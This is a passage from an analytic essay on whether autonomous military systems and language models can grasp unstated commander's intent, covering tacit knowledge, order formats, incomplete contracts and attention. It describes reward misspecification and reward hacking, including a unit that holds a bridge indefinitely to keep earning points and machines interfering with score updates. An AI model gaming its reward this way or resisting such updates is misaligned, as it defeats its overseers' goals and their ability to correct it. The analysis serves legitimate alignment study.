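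Dennett suggests a better way to check, using the example of a man making himself a midnight snack. We are convinced that the man is acting intelligently because he would have done something else if the turkey had been poisoned or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. He does not have to consider these possibilities on an ordinary night, but if one of them is true and he has been told so, it has to change what he does.

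## Knowledge that people use but do not state

Someone making a midnight snack knows how stiff a knife must be to spread mayonnaise, but has probably never put this into words. Philosophers call such knowledge *tacit*, and it makes up much of implicit intent.

Apart from the relevance problem, sceptics can argue that designers could never write down all the background to an order, because officers cannot state some of what they know.

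### Skill without rules

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a large crowd but cannot say how. Polanyi considered the objection that they lack only the means to express what they know. The police had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and a witness could convey a face quite well by choosing among them. But the witness still had to match each picture to a memory, and could not say how.

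In an earlier book he gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle back up. In modern notation, a bicycle leaning at angle θ and travelling at speed v balances if it turns in a circle of radius r, where

tan θ = v² / (g r)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the rider must turn four times as tightly. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. A machine, however, can calculate the turn many times a second and steer accordingly, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. A rule that is useless to a human learner may therefore be perfectly good for a machine.

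The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that skill cannot consist of consulting rules. Suppose that acting intelligently required a person to consider a rule and then follow it. People can consider rules well or badly, for instance by choosing one that doesn't suit the case. To consider them intelligently, a person would first have to consider a further rule about which rules to consider, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act. Since people do act intelligently, they must at some point simply know how to do something. Dreyfus's regress of contexts has the same form.

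Ryle's argument works against rules that someone has to consult. A computer's circuits carry out its instructions without consulting a further rule about how to do so. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson made a related point about people in 2001, arguing that a person can use knowledge without first thinking about it, so skill may still be knowledge of facts. The regress does show that a list of rules is never enough, because something has to apply them.

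Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people get beyond rules in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named. With practice the driver also goes by the sound of the engine, which is hard to describe in a rule. A competent driver chooses a goal and decides what to attend to. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast into a bend, but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the accelerator without deciding to. On this account, a designer who asks experts for their rules gets the rules they learned as beginners, and a machine that follows them will perform like a beginner or a little better.

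The brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was not consciously working through rules, though his brain may still have been using them unconsciously. A test of one player is also not much evidence.

The account also fits routine skill better than the situations that matter most for commander's intent. The company commanders who did well in Shattuck's experiment worked out where the forces were and referred to the written order, which is closer to what the Dreyfus brothers called competence than to what they called expertise. The brothers accepted that experts deliberate when they have time and the situation is unfamiliar.

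### Three kinds of tacit knowledge at the bridge

Whether anyone could give a machine this knowledge depends on why it is tacit. In 2010 the sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying how physicists work, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be stated but is not. People may keep it secret, assume that the listener already has it, or not realise that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which was essential because a long lead had too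 much inductance. Some builders got it right without understanding why, and the explanation was published only later.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living there. Keeping a bicycle upright is somatic, but riding it through traffic is collective, because a cyclist has to know what drivers in that city expect. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can repeat the same salute all day, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion, and anyone who repeated one exactly would seem to be joking, hostile or mad.

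Most of what the bridge order leaves out is relational knowledge. Somebody at brigade headquarters could say in a sentence that the bridge must carry tanks afterward, that a patrol is coming back across at 0545, or that the ford upstream would do just as well, but nobody realises the machine needs this information. An officer writing the order may leave out the patrol because every human subordinate was at the briefing where someone mentioned it.

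The order relies less on somatic knowledge, but carrying it out may still require some. A driver may feel through the seat that the road is giving way, and a soldier probing for mines by hand learns to tell a stone from a casing by its resistance. A longer explanation would not help a machine do this. It needs sensors that detect the same events, or equally informative ones, and practice in acting on them.

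Officers collectively hold the standard for how long to wait for a stalled bus when the deadline is ten minutes away, and for how much risk to its own vehicles the unit should accept for the sake of the passengers. Officers in the same army would not all give the same answer, though they would probably agree that some answers were plainly wrong. No single officer knows the whole standard, and it changes. If another unit fired on a bus last month and killed a family, officers may now wait longer, even though nobody has changed an order. A machine would have to learn the standard from the people who maintain it, and keep learning as it changes.

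Some gaps combine these kinds. Recognising that the forty people approaching in the dark are refugees may take a report that nobody passed on, a good view of how they are walking, and some familiarity with how people in that district behave when they flee.

### What officers could put into words

In the 1990s researchers at Yale and the US Military Academy tried to get US Army officers to state what experience had taught them. For *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (1994), Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues interviewed 81 officers who led platoons, companies or battalions. They asked each officer for a story about learning a lesson in leadership, and explained that they did not want doctrine. They counted a lesson as tacit if it guided action and served a goal officers cared about, and if officers had to learn it largely without help. This definition was broader than Polanyi's, since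 a lesson could meet it and still be easy to state.

The researchers rewrote the lessons as rules. One battalion commander had noticed that his company commanders were so eager to impress that they took on missions without asking for help. One of them worked his company overtime for two weeks on a job that would have taken two days with more resources. The resulting rule applies when company commanders badly want to succeed, tend to take on more than their units can manage, and are reluctant to ask for help. The battalion commander should then require them to assess their resources before accepting a mission.

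The interviews yielded 174 rules. About three-quarters made existing doctrine more concrete, and the rest filled gaps in it or marked its limits. For example, doctrine required officers to pass on orders from above as their own, but some company commanders had learned when it was better not to.

Officers can state a good deal that their training did not teach them. The interviews do not show what share of their tacit knowledge this is, because the researchers could collect only what officers managed to say. Some officers told a story that they felt had taught them something but could not state the lesson even when pressed, so those lessons produced no rules.

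Ryle's point applies to the rules that did result. A battalion commander who knows the rule about ambitious subordinates still has to notice that a captain is reluctant to ask for help, when the captain may be hiding that reluctance or may not need help. The researchers had a similar difficulty applying their own definition of tacit knowledge. Two raters, only one of whom had military experience, judged whether each of 48 stories contained tacit knowledge, and they disagreed about 13. Horvath and colleagues attributed eight of those disagreements to the civilian's lack of military background. If they were right, the written definition was not enough for someone without that background.

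The project then turned some of the rules into tests. Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, gave them to 562 officers from 44 battalions. Each question described a problem, such as a battalion commander who takes out his anger on whoever brings bad news, and listed several responses. Officers rated each response from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). The researchers had no independent way of knowing the right answers, so they compared these ratings with those of a group of highly successful officers. Leaving aside a correction for how widely each person spread their ratings, an officer's score was

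Σ (x − m)² / s

where x is the officer's rating of a response, m is the experts' average and s is the standard deviation of the experts' ratings. A low score is good. If the experts average 6, a rating of 7 adds 1/s to the score and a rating of 3 adds 9/s. Dividing by s makes a response count for less when the experts disagreed about it.

Officers also rated their colleagues' effectiveness as leaders. Platoon leaders who answered more like the experts got slightly better ratings from their superiors, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Platoon leaders' scores were not significantly correlated with their peers' ratings. Company commanders' scores correlated with ratings from peers instead of superiors, at about 0.20 for overall effectiveness. Battalion commanders' scores had a correlation of 0.42 with superiors' overall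 ratings, but this was based on only 24 commanders, and their scores had no link with subordinates' overall ratings. Among platoon leaders and company commanders, the scores helped predict ratings beyond what a verbal reasoning test could. Time in the job was not related to the scores at any level, which agrees with Shattuck's finding that time served with a commander did not help officers match his intent.

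A written test can therefore capture some of what makes officers effective, at least as judged by certain colleagues. But the Army had chosen the experts partly based on their superiors' reports, so a good score may mean that an officer shares the opinions that superiors reward. Hedlund and colleagues say that this makes the link with superiors' ratings unsurprising. The low correlations also do not show that the remaining knowledge is impossible to write down, since ratings are unreliable and leadership depends on more than knowledge.

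The project also left out most of what the unit at the bridge would need. *Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders* (Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues, 1999), a later summary, explains that the project excluded purely technical and tactical knowledge and kept only knowledge about managing oneself and other people. Some of this knowledge bears on intent. One battalion commander's rule was to hold regular meetings with soldiers to clarify what he wanted, because his guidance became distorted as it passed down the chain of command. But the research cannot show how much an experienced officer could write down about taking a bridge.

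### Talk that nobody records

Collins and Thorne argue that language models have not picked up most tacit knowledge indirectly from text, because experts form many of their judgments in conversation, which the models have no access to. A defender of machines might expect otherwise, since the models learn from far more text than any interviewer could collect.

Their main example is from the physics of gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Physicists detect them by comparing beams of light that have travelled through long vacuum tubes. Collins sent a small group of these physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked this method, and asked whether they would follow it up. One replied that the professor "knows how to write a scientific paper", but they still chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little,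 and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. The paper also looked to them like another of the attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously.

Collins and Thorne argue that these judgments are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists learn to make them mainly by talking within small, closed groups. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the same verdict from written sources, in which fringe ideas get little support. But they doubt that physicists would accept this as a substitute for judgment, because a method that dismissed whatever was rare in print would also dismiss every radical new idea.

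However, they did not ask a model to assess the paper. Evidence for several of the physicists' reasons is in written records, such as the author's publications and the journal's pattern of citations. Judging how much mutual citation is too much is harder, and the physicists' sense of their field seems to matter for that. The example is good evidence of how physicists come to make such judgments, but weaker evidence that a machine could not reach them another way.

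Collins and Thorne tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one-third to two-thirds. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat. In April 2025, all 20 models recommended switching and none considered the goat's value. All ten people who answered the same question mentioned the goat's value.

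The contrast is striking but probably a little overstated, because the researchers set aside four of the fourteen human replies, including two that gave no explanation and may have missed the point about the goat. Results from April 2025 are also weak evidence about current models. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would solve the puzzle because people would have discussed it in writing. That makes their explanation difficult to test with any published puzzle, so a fair test needs new puzzles each time.

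### If someone made the records

One could object that the physicists' talk is unavailable to models only because nobody recorded it. An army could record its planning meetings, back briefs and radio traffic and train a model on them. Collins and Thorne accept much of this. They write that models can now handle speech and that "the potential is there", but they think it would be dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled conversation.

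The objection is nearly decisive for relational knowledge, since people could say all of it and do tell each other much of it. But new relational knowledge appears constantly. The patrol's return at 0545 is a fact about one night that no archive of old meetings contains, so the unit needs a live connection to the people who know it. Recordings of talk also miss whatever nobody thinks to mention. The early laser builders would not have discussed the length of a lead because they did not know it mattered, but a photograph of the apparatus would have shown it.

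Recorded talk does little to teach a machine somatic knowledge, but sensor data can help. Engineers can record a vehicle's sensor readings on soft ground or a weak roadway and let the machine practise. Few vehicles have been on a bridge as it began to collapse, so data would be scarce and some would have to be simulated. This is a difficult engineering problem, though drivers' inability to describe what they feel adds little to the difficulty.

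The objection is least certain for collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a community of experts and learning from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. But they say even Collins could not make all the judgments those physicists made, because he had never apprenticed in physics as a whole. They conclude that a learner needs exposure in the right order, and that someone has to decide whose talk to trust. Scientists decide this by controlling who belongs to the group.

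An army seems better placed to meet these conditions than a company that collects text from the internet. It already decides who teaches at its schools and in what order officers learn, and could give a model recordings in the same order. Getting officers to speak candidly may be a bigger problem. The Yale and West Point interviewers promised officers complete anonymity because they wanted lessons that people rarely discuss openly. Officers who knew a machine was recording them might stop sharing those lessons, which are the most valuable to record.

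Recordings also leave out the correction that a member of a community gets. A lieutenant who waits too long for the bus, or not long enough, hears about it afterward from people whose opinion matters. Officers could correct a model in much the same way during exercises, and would have to keep doing so as their standards changed. The model would then have something like a place in the unit, rather than just a set of records. Collins and Thorne suggest giving models this kind of structured upbringing as an experiment, partly because researchers could vary it in ways that would be unethical with people.

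## Writing intent in a form machines can read

An army could write its intent in a form that a computer can process, instead of training a machine on officers' conversations. Defence researchers have been trying to do this since the 1990s. Their formats handle the explicit part of an order quite well, and a few are also designed to capture the implicit part.

### Orders as data

The best-known format is Battle Management Language. According to *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, it began at the US Army's modelling and simulation office, which published a standard in 1999. The standard sorted the terms of military doctrine under five headings (who, what, when, where and why) so that headquarters software could exchange orders with simulations. Its developers wanted it to become the standard way to represent a "digitized commander's intent".

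The bridge order fits this format completely. The autonomous unit (who) must secure (what) the bridge (where) by 0600 (when) so that the brigade can cross (why). But this version contains no more information than the original eleven words. A program that reads "enable crossing" under "why" still has to learn from another source that tanks need an intact roadway. Unlike a human unit, which knows how to secure a bridge, software that cannot plan also needs someone to break the task under "what" into steps.

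Hieb and Schade (2007) noted that no well-established method existed for modelling command intent. They wanted a language unambiguous enough for software to process, yet expressive enough to convey a commander's goals. These aims conflict in practice, because a word such as "secure" is useful to a commander for the many situations it covers, and a designer can only make it unambiguous by choosing among them.

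### A field for the commander's style

In 2008 Per Gustavsson, of the Swedish defence company Saab, and four co-authors proposed a machine-readable format for intent. As Holder describes it, they wanted to make intent less ambiguous for multinational forces, so the format includes some of what a commander usually leaves implicit. Fields called *expressives* record the commander's style: experience, willingness to take risks, use of force, diplomacy, ethics, norms, creativity and unorthodox behaviour. For example, officers in a Nordic battle group might all know that their commander prefers to use little violence, but officers from other armies might not know this.

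Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, works through a case at Skavsta airport in Sweden. The commander's desired end state is partly that mortars cannot affect the airport. The format turns this into a statement that, from a certain time on, there are no reports of mortar fire at Skavsta. It then lists actions against the enemy company that might suppress the mortars, with the likelihood that each will work:

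| Action | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that chose the most likely action would send the jets to destroy the company. But this commander's entry for use of force is "low", and under doctrine, disrupting or diverting an enemy is less violent than destroying it. If the program excludes destruction, its best choice is to have the infantry disrupt the company. The use-of-force entry has changed the decision, presumably in a way the commander would approve of, though the order did not mention violence.

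However, "low" does not specify how much chance of success the commander would give up to reduce the violence. Here, the less violent option lowers that chance by 30 percentage points. The commander might accept that on a quiet night but not when aircraft full of wounded soldiers are about to land. Designers could replace "low" with a number, but the right number would also vary with the situation. What to enter under "ethics" is even less clear.

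The formal version of the end state also omits part of what the commander wanted, which was an airport that mortars *cannot* hit. The formal condition is met when there are no reports of mortar fire, so it holds even if the enemy has moved mortars into range but not yet fired them. A better formula could refer to the mortars' range and position, but someone would first have to notice that the original was wrong.

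*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) offered this approach as a contribution to standards for military simulation. George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* describes a project with a similar approach, which combines logic and rules for reasoning about time intervals with an ontology, a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. As with frame axioms, such a system can reason only about properties that its designers thought to include.

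### Seven types of intent behaviour

Holder started from what soldiers might expect of a robot that understood their intent. His report for the Army Research Laboratory sets out seven types of behaviour for robots that take spoken orders:

| Type | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Go to a waypoint and watch | A list of commands, a route and a shared map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Object recognition, and a sense of whose viewpoint "behind" assumes |
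| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Knowledge of terrain and lines of sight |
| 4. Determining the task | Search these buildings for threats | Knowledge of what counts as a threat here and where to look |
| 5. Adapting to changes | Break off a task to recover a casualty | A ranking of tasks, the desired end state, and signs that the situation has changed |
| 6. Several people | Take instructions from a whole team | Each person's role, and whose input has priority |
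| 7. No consistent human input | Choose its own tasks to serve a mission | Something like commander's intent, and a model of risks and rewards |

Holder thought that only types 4 and above test whether a robot grasps intent, because in the first three the robot receives exact instructions. The unit at the bridge needs at least type 5. It is also armed, and Holder did not expect robots to have authority to use lethal force in the near future. He thought a robot with that authority would need a much wider set of rules, for instance about harm to civilians and when to capture an enemy instead of killing him.

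His examples of rules that could stand in for implicit knowledge are "minimize harm to humans" and "always give priority to casualty assistance". Designers would also have to match each rule to the missions and contexts where it applies. The casualty rule shows how hard this is. Holder's discussions with soldiers suggested that they readily weigh rescuing a comrade against keeping contact with the enemy when the rescue could endanger other soldiers and the mission. The rule therefore needs an exception, and the robot needs a way to recognise when the exception applies, which is where Dreyfus's regress of contexts starts.

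Holder also worried that preparing a robot could take so much work that it would defeat the purpose of having one. A partial solution in his report is to restrict the robot's vocabulary and reasoning to the situations it is likely to encounter. This would make the earlier types easier to build, but commander's intent is most useful in unlikely situations. Even type 5, which can adapt to changes its designers foresaw, depends on someone having given the robot the signs that a new phase has begun or that the plan has failed.

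### From free text to goals and constraints

Commanders probably won't want to write in a formal language, so some researchers have built software that translates ordinary prose into one. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) describes such software for the board game Risk, in which players fight over territories on a map.

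The researchers recruited 230 people online. Each player saw where two opponents had placed their troops and then placed 14 troops of their own. The player rated six fixed goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints from a list, such as having troops on a particular continent, and described the strategy in ordinary prose. This produced 1,053 examples with descriptions about 100 words long. The researchers then trained a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the prose and the troop positions. For each goal, the model had to predict which of five 40-point bands contained the player's rating.

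They tested the model on 30 examples that they had held back from training. They gave the same task to 114 people and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT, after a tutorial or a long prompt with one worked example. The average numbers of correct answers were:

| | Goals (out of 6) | Constraints (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did significantly better than both the people and ChatGPT, but it still got more than half of the goals wrong. Random guessing among five bands would get 1.2 goals right on average, so the people were not far above chance. They were not officers and had only just learned the task, but the rating scale probably also caused some of their errors. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that each player had a personal idea of what a given rating meant. A reader could therefore understand a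 strategy and still choose the wrong band. The constraint scores may be inflated, because in the paper's illustration, correctly leaving a slot empty counts as a correct prediction.

The fixed list of goals is a more serious limit. A player whose aim was to help a friend win could say so in the description, but the translation would lose it unless one of the six goals covered it. The descriptions may also be easier to translate than real orders, because the players chose their goals and constraints first and probably reused their wording. The researchers also did not train a program to play by the translated intent, so the experiment does not show whether the players would have liked how it played.

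### A tool that briefs its reading back

In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) went on to derive a score from the text. They expect future planning software to test many courses of action in a simulated war game. To rank them, the software needs a measure of effectiveness that reflects the commander's intent, and currently someone has to program that measure by hand.

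Schadd and colleagues' tool reads a freely written intent and uses its language and grammar to find the relevant information. It then shows this information to the commander visually, as a kind of back brief, and derives a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate. They proposed a numerical measure of how well the tool understood an intent, and showed the results to platoon commanders from the Dutch army's 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were "positively surprised" by its level of understanding and appreciated the chance to check it.

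This is encouraging, although their surprise depends on how little they expected. The back brief is probably the most useful part of the tool, because a commander can see at once if the tool has misread a place or a task. It is less likely to reveal what the commander forgot to write, because an accurate picture of an incomplete intent will still look right to them.

Omissions also do more damage in a score than in an order to a person. A staff officer may compare three plans, all sensible by professional standards, but a program that tests thousands is much more likely to find one that scores well by sacrificing something the score leaves out.

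### Contracts and implied terms

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties would not expect delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

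Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scores that many AI systems learn to maximise, and argue that both are incomplete for much the same reasons. Most of these reasons apply at the bridge too. Nobody thought of the barge that hit the pier. The staff officer could have mentioned the ford and the patrol, but listing everything like that would take too long. It is hard to state at all how long to wait for a stalled bus. And some information, such as the cancellation of the crossing, does not exist yet when the commander writes the order. Better drafting helps with some of these gaps, but they conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

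This supports the sceptics' premise that no specification captures all the background to an order. But people do business with incomplete contracts every day. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. A robot that earns points only for boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to *implied terms*, which law and custom add to what the parties wrote. The worker expects blame, a bill for the damage or a guilty conscience, and so treats avoiding the vase as part of the contract.

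Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation, and that count predicted condemnation against them. They do not recommend programming the robot with a list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Knocking over the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients thought the vase was sacred. For the unit at the bridge, the relevant community would include the officers who share a standard for how long to wait for the bus. The proposal relies on the machine's ability to interpret its surroundings, but leaves open how to build that ability.

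They also discuss a way to broaden the specification itself. Economists have found that when a contract cannot cover everything, it is sometimes best to sell the firm to the person who runs it, who then has a reason to care about all of its profits. The equivalent for a machine is a score that includes the wider results its task is meant to serve. Commander's intent already does something like this by giving subordinates the purpose as well as the task. If the unit's score depends on whether the brigade gets across, a ruined roadway lowers it even if nobody mentioned the road.

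But an intent statement usually also contains key tasks, and scoring these can backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep a machine from moving on to the real one. Suppose a unit earns one point for every hour it holds a bridge and 100 points when the brigade crosses, after which it spends 200 hours in reserve earning nothing. The crossing then earns less than half a point an hour on average, so a unit that maximised its long-run average would keep holding the bridge and never let the brigade cross.

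### The cost of leaving something out

A small calculation shows what an omission can cost. Suppose the unit has ten units of effort to divide among speed (a), clearing the enemy (b) and sparing the bridge (c). The commander values each at the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units of effort do the most good:

true value = √a + √b + √c, where a + b + c = 10

The best plan gives each goal 3.33 units of effort, for a true value of 3 × √3.33 ≈ 5.48. If the designers leave the bridge out of the score, the unit maximises √a + √b instead. It then spends five units of effort on speed, five on the enemy and none on the bridge. The plan looks better to anyone who sees only the score, which rises from 3.65 to 4.47, but its true value falls from 5.48 to 4.47.

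Even a rough mention of the bridge would prevent most of this loss. If the designers include it at half its proper weight, the unit puts 1.11 units of effort into it and the true value is about 5.27. Omitting something entirely is therefore a more serious problem than giving it the wrong weight. A specification can be quite inaccurate about the things it mentions and still work well, which is encouraging for short lists of priorities like the ones in Winner and colleagues' experiment.

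Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a score that depends on only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. If the machine's efforts settle on a final state, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could raise its score by giving up a little more of that feature. This is why the bridge gets no effort in the calculation above.

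They also show when the loss has no limit. Let s be a state of the world, U(s) its true value to the person, and C(s) ≤ 0 the condition that resources allow it. The first requirement is that, for every level of value u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second requirement is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. If both hold, a machine that keeps maximising a fixed, incomplete score will eventually push the true value below any level, whatever method it uses. In the bridge calculation the loss stops at about 1, because effort cannot fall below zero. It could be much larger if the unit could gain time by actively wrecking the bridge.

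The word "eventually" matters because the true value can rise before it falls. It does so in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, where software recommends online content using a score that covers advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but omits diversity and the community's well-being. A unit that stops work at 0600 might therefore stop while it is still doing good. The result also depends on trade-offs between the features. If the quickest way to take the bridge also happened to leave it undamaged, omitting the bridge's condition from the score would do no harm.

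Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the machine to leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the unmentioned features are numerous and unknown. It is harder still for a unit that must drive people off a bridge by force.

The other remedy is for a person to update the score regularly to include whichever features matter most at the time. This guarantees an improvement if the machine does not waste resources, change the world too much between updates, or interfere with the updates. In a battle, limiting change between updates is the difficult condition to meet, because a shell can break a roadway in a second and headquarters may take several minutes to find out.

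### Asking before acting

These remedies suggest a reply to the sceptics. An incomplete specification can still be good enough if the machine asks about doubtful cases or defers to a person. Parties to a contract handle gaps the same way, by planning to renegotiate once they know more or by leaving disputes to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to research on machines that treat their score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, which gives them a reason to value human input.

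Holder allows his robots to ask for clarification, but notes that a robot would still have to recognize when it needs to ask and what needs clarifying. A unit that has not connected the message about the cancelled crossing with its own orders has no reason to ask about it. A learned model that can infer the purpose of an order might notice more of these connections, but a rule-based machine faces the relevance problem again.

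A cruder policy avoids some of this difficulty by having the unit ask before doing anything it cannot undo. It would check with headquarters before shelling the bridge, even if it knew nothing about the weight of tanks. It would also check before the 0530 attack, and headquarters could tell it that the crossing was off. To follow this policy, the unit needs to know which of its actions are irreversible, which is much less to know than everything that might make them wrong.

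The policy works less well once the shooting starts. Returning fire is irreversible, and a unit that asked permission every time would soon be destroyed. Delay can also do permanent harm, as some of Shattuck's company commanders found when they waited for more information. The enemy may also jam the radio. The commander can specify what to do when nobody answers, but a default of holding fire and waiting that is right at 0200 may be wrong by 0550.

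## How learned models take in unstated context

When the enemy has jammed the radio, the unit at the bridge has only its order, its sensors and the background knowledge it already has. Those who think machines can grasp a commander's intent argue that training has already given a learned model most of the context an order leaves out.

In the strongest version of their reply, they accept everything the sceptics claim about specifications. But people who share a background write in ways that depend on it, and they have left an enormous record. To learn to predict that record well, a program has to pick up much of the background. Nobody has to list the facts, and Dreyfus's regress never starts because the program has no rules to look up. The program can also learn from what experts did without being told how they did it. For the reply to hold, a learned model only has to be right about as often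 as an officer is.

### Predicting what writers leave out

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be parts of words.) It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or *weights*, to raise the probability of the word the writer actually used. The usual penalty for each word is

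loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Take the sentence "The shelling had cracked two of the bridge's piers, so the tanks crossed at the ford." A model that had learned only which words tend to follow "crossed at the" might give "ford" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. A model that had also picked up that tanks are heavy, that cracked piers are weak and that a ford is another way over a river might give it 0.6, for a loss of 0.5. The sentence mentions none of these facts because the writer expected readers to know them. Training therefore rewards a model for supplying the kind of background that commanders leave out of orders.

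However, a model can predict well for a bad reason. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that identified horses by detecting a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tests did not reveal the fault. A language model could similarly learn that bridges captured at night are never wired with explosives, if most accounts of night attacks in its training data came from a campaign in which the defenders had none.

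A 2017 experiment, recounted in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), undermined the theory behind the worry that large networks merely memorise their training data. Networks with millions of weights could memorise completely random labels, yet the same kind of network did well on new examples when the data had real structure. Freeborn argues that such systems often form internal models of real regularities, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many fragments that are each reliable in their own area instead of a few principles that apply everywhere.

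He leaves language models for separate treatment, so for them this is only a hypothesis. If it holds, a model might handle damaged bridges and refugee columns well separately but do badly when refugees are crossing a damaged bridge. An officer would find it hard to predict which combinations would cause trouble.

### Attention as a measure of relevance

To predict a word, a model often needs something from much earlier in the text. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which finds it through attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Roughly, the query represents what would help in processing this word, the key represents what a word has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The formula is

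Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives each pair a score. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the lists. For each word, the softmax function then turns the scores sᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

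Suppose a model is drafting a plan and has just written "shell". Three earlier words, "tanks", "0600" and "river", have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the information that reaches "shell" comes from "tanks". For the word "deadline", the same three words could have quite different weights. A real model repeats this many times in each layer, and training determines which words score highly together.

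The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. A thousand words make a million pairs, and a hundred thousand words make ten billion. Models that generate text compare each word only with itself and earlier words, which roughly halves the number. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) notes that sparse attention reduces the computation by skipping some of the pairs. It adds that attention is good at finding relevant words but does not itself contain causal rules. Linking "shell" to "tanks" is only a first step towards working out that shelling could ruin the crossing.

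This answers part of Fodor's challenge. Attention can examine everything in the text because each examination takes only a little arithmetic, whereas Dennett's robots needed a proof. The model does not have to search the knowledge stored in its weights. Research that Budding cites suggests that some layers work like a memory in which a pattern in the input retrieves the information associated with it. Facts that match nothing in the input contribute little. As for Hamlet's problem, the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word and then stops. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can go on for longer, so training or a limit set by the operator has to determine when they stop.

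Attention cannot give weight to a report that the model never receives. If news of the dam release is in a river authority's database, a person or another program has to pass it on. A brigade receives far more reports than anyone would send to a single unit, so whoever selects them faces Fodor's question again. The formula also does not explain why training puts the weight on the right words, which is the explanation Fodor wanted.

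*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models have a "prediction frame problem" because they remain limited to their original training data. This seems overstated for single facts. A message about the cancelled crossing can change the model's output without further training if it is in the model's input. The criticism applies better to gradual changes that nobody thinks to write down, such as officers waiting longer for buses after last month's shooting.

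### Training on human judgments

A model that has only learned to predict text does not treat an order as something to carry out. Given "secure the bridge by 0600", it may well continue with the next paragraph of the order. Developers change this with further training. In a common method, people compare two responses to the same instruction and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each response a score r that fits their choices:

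P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

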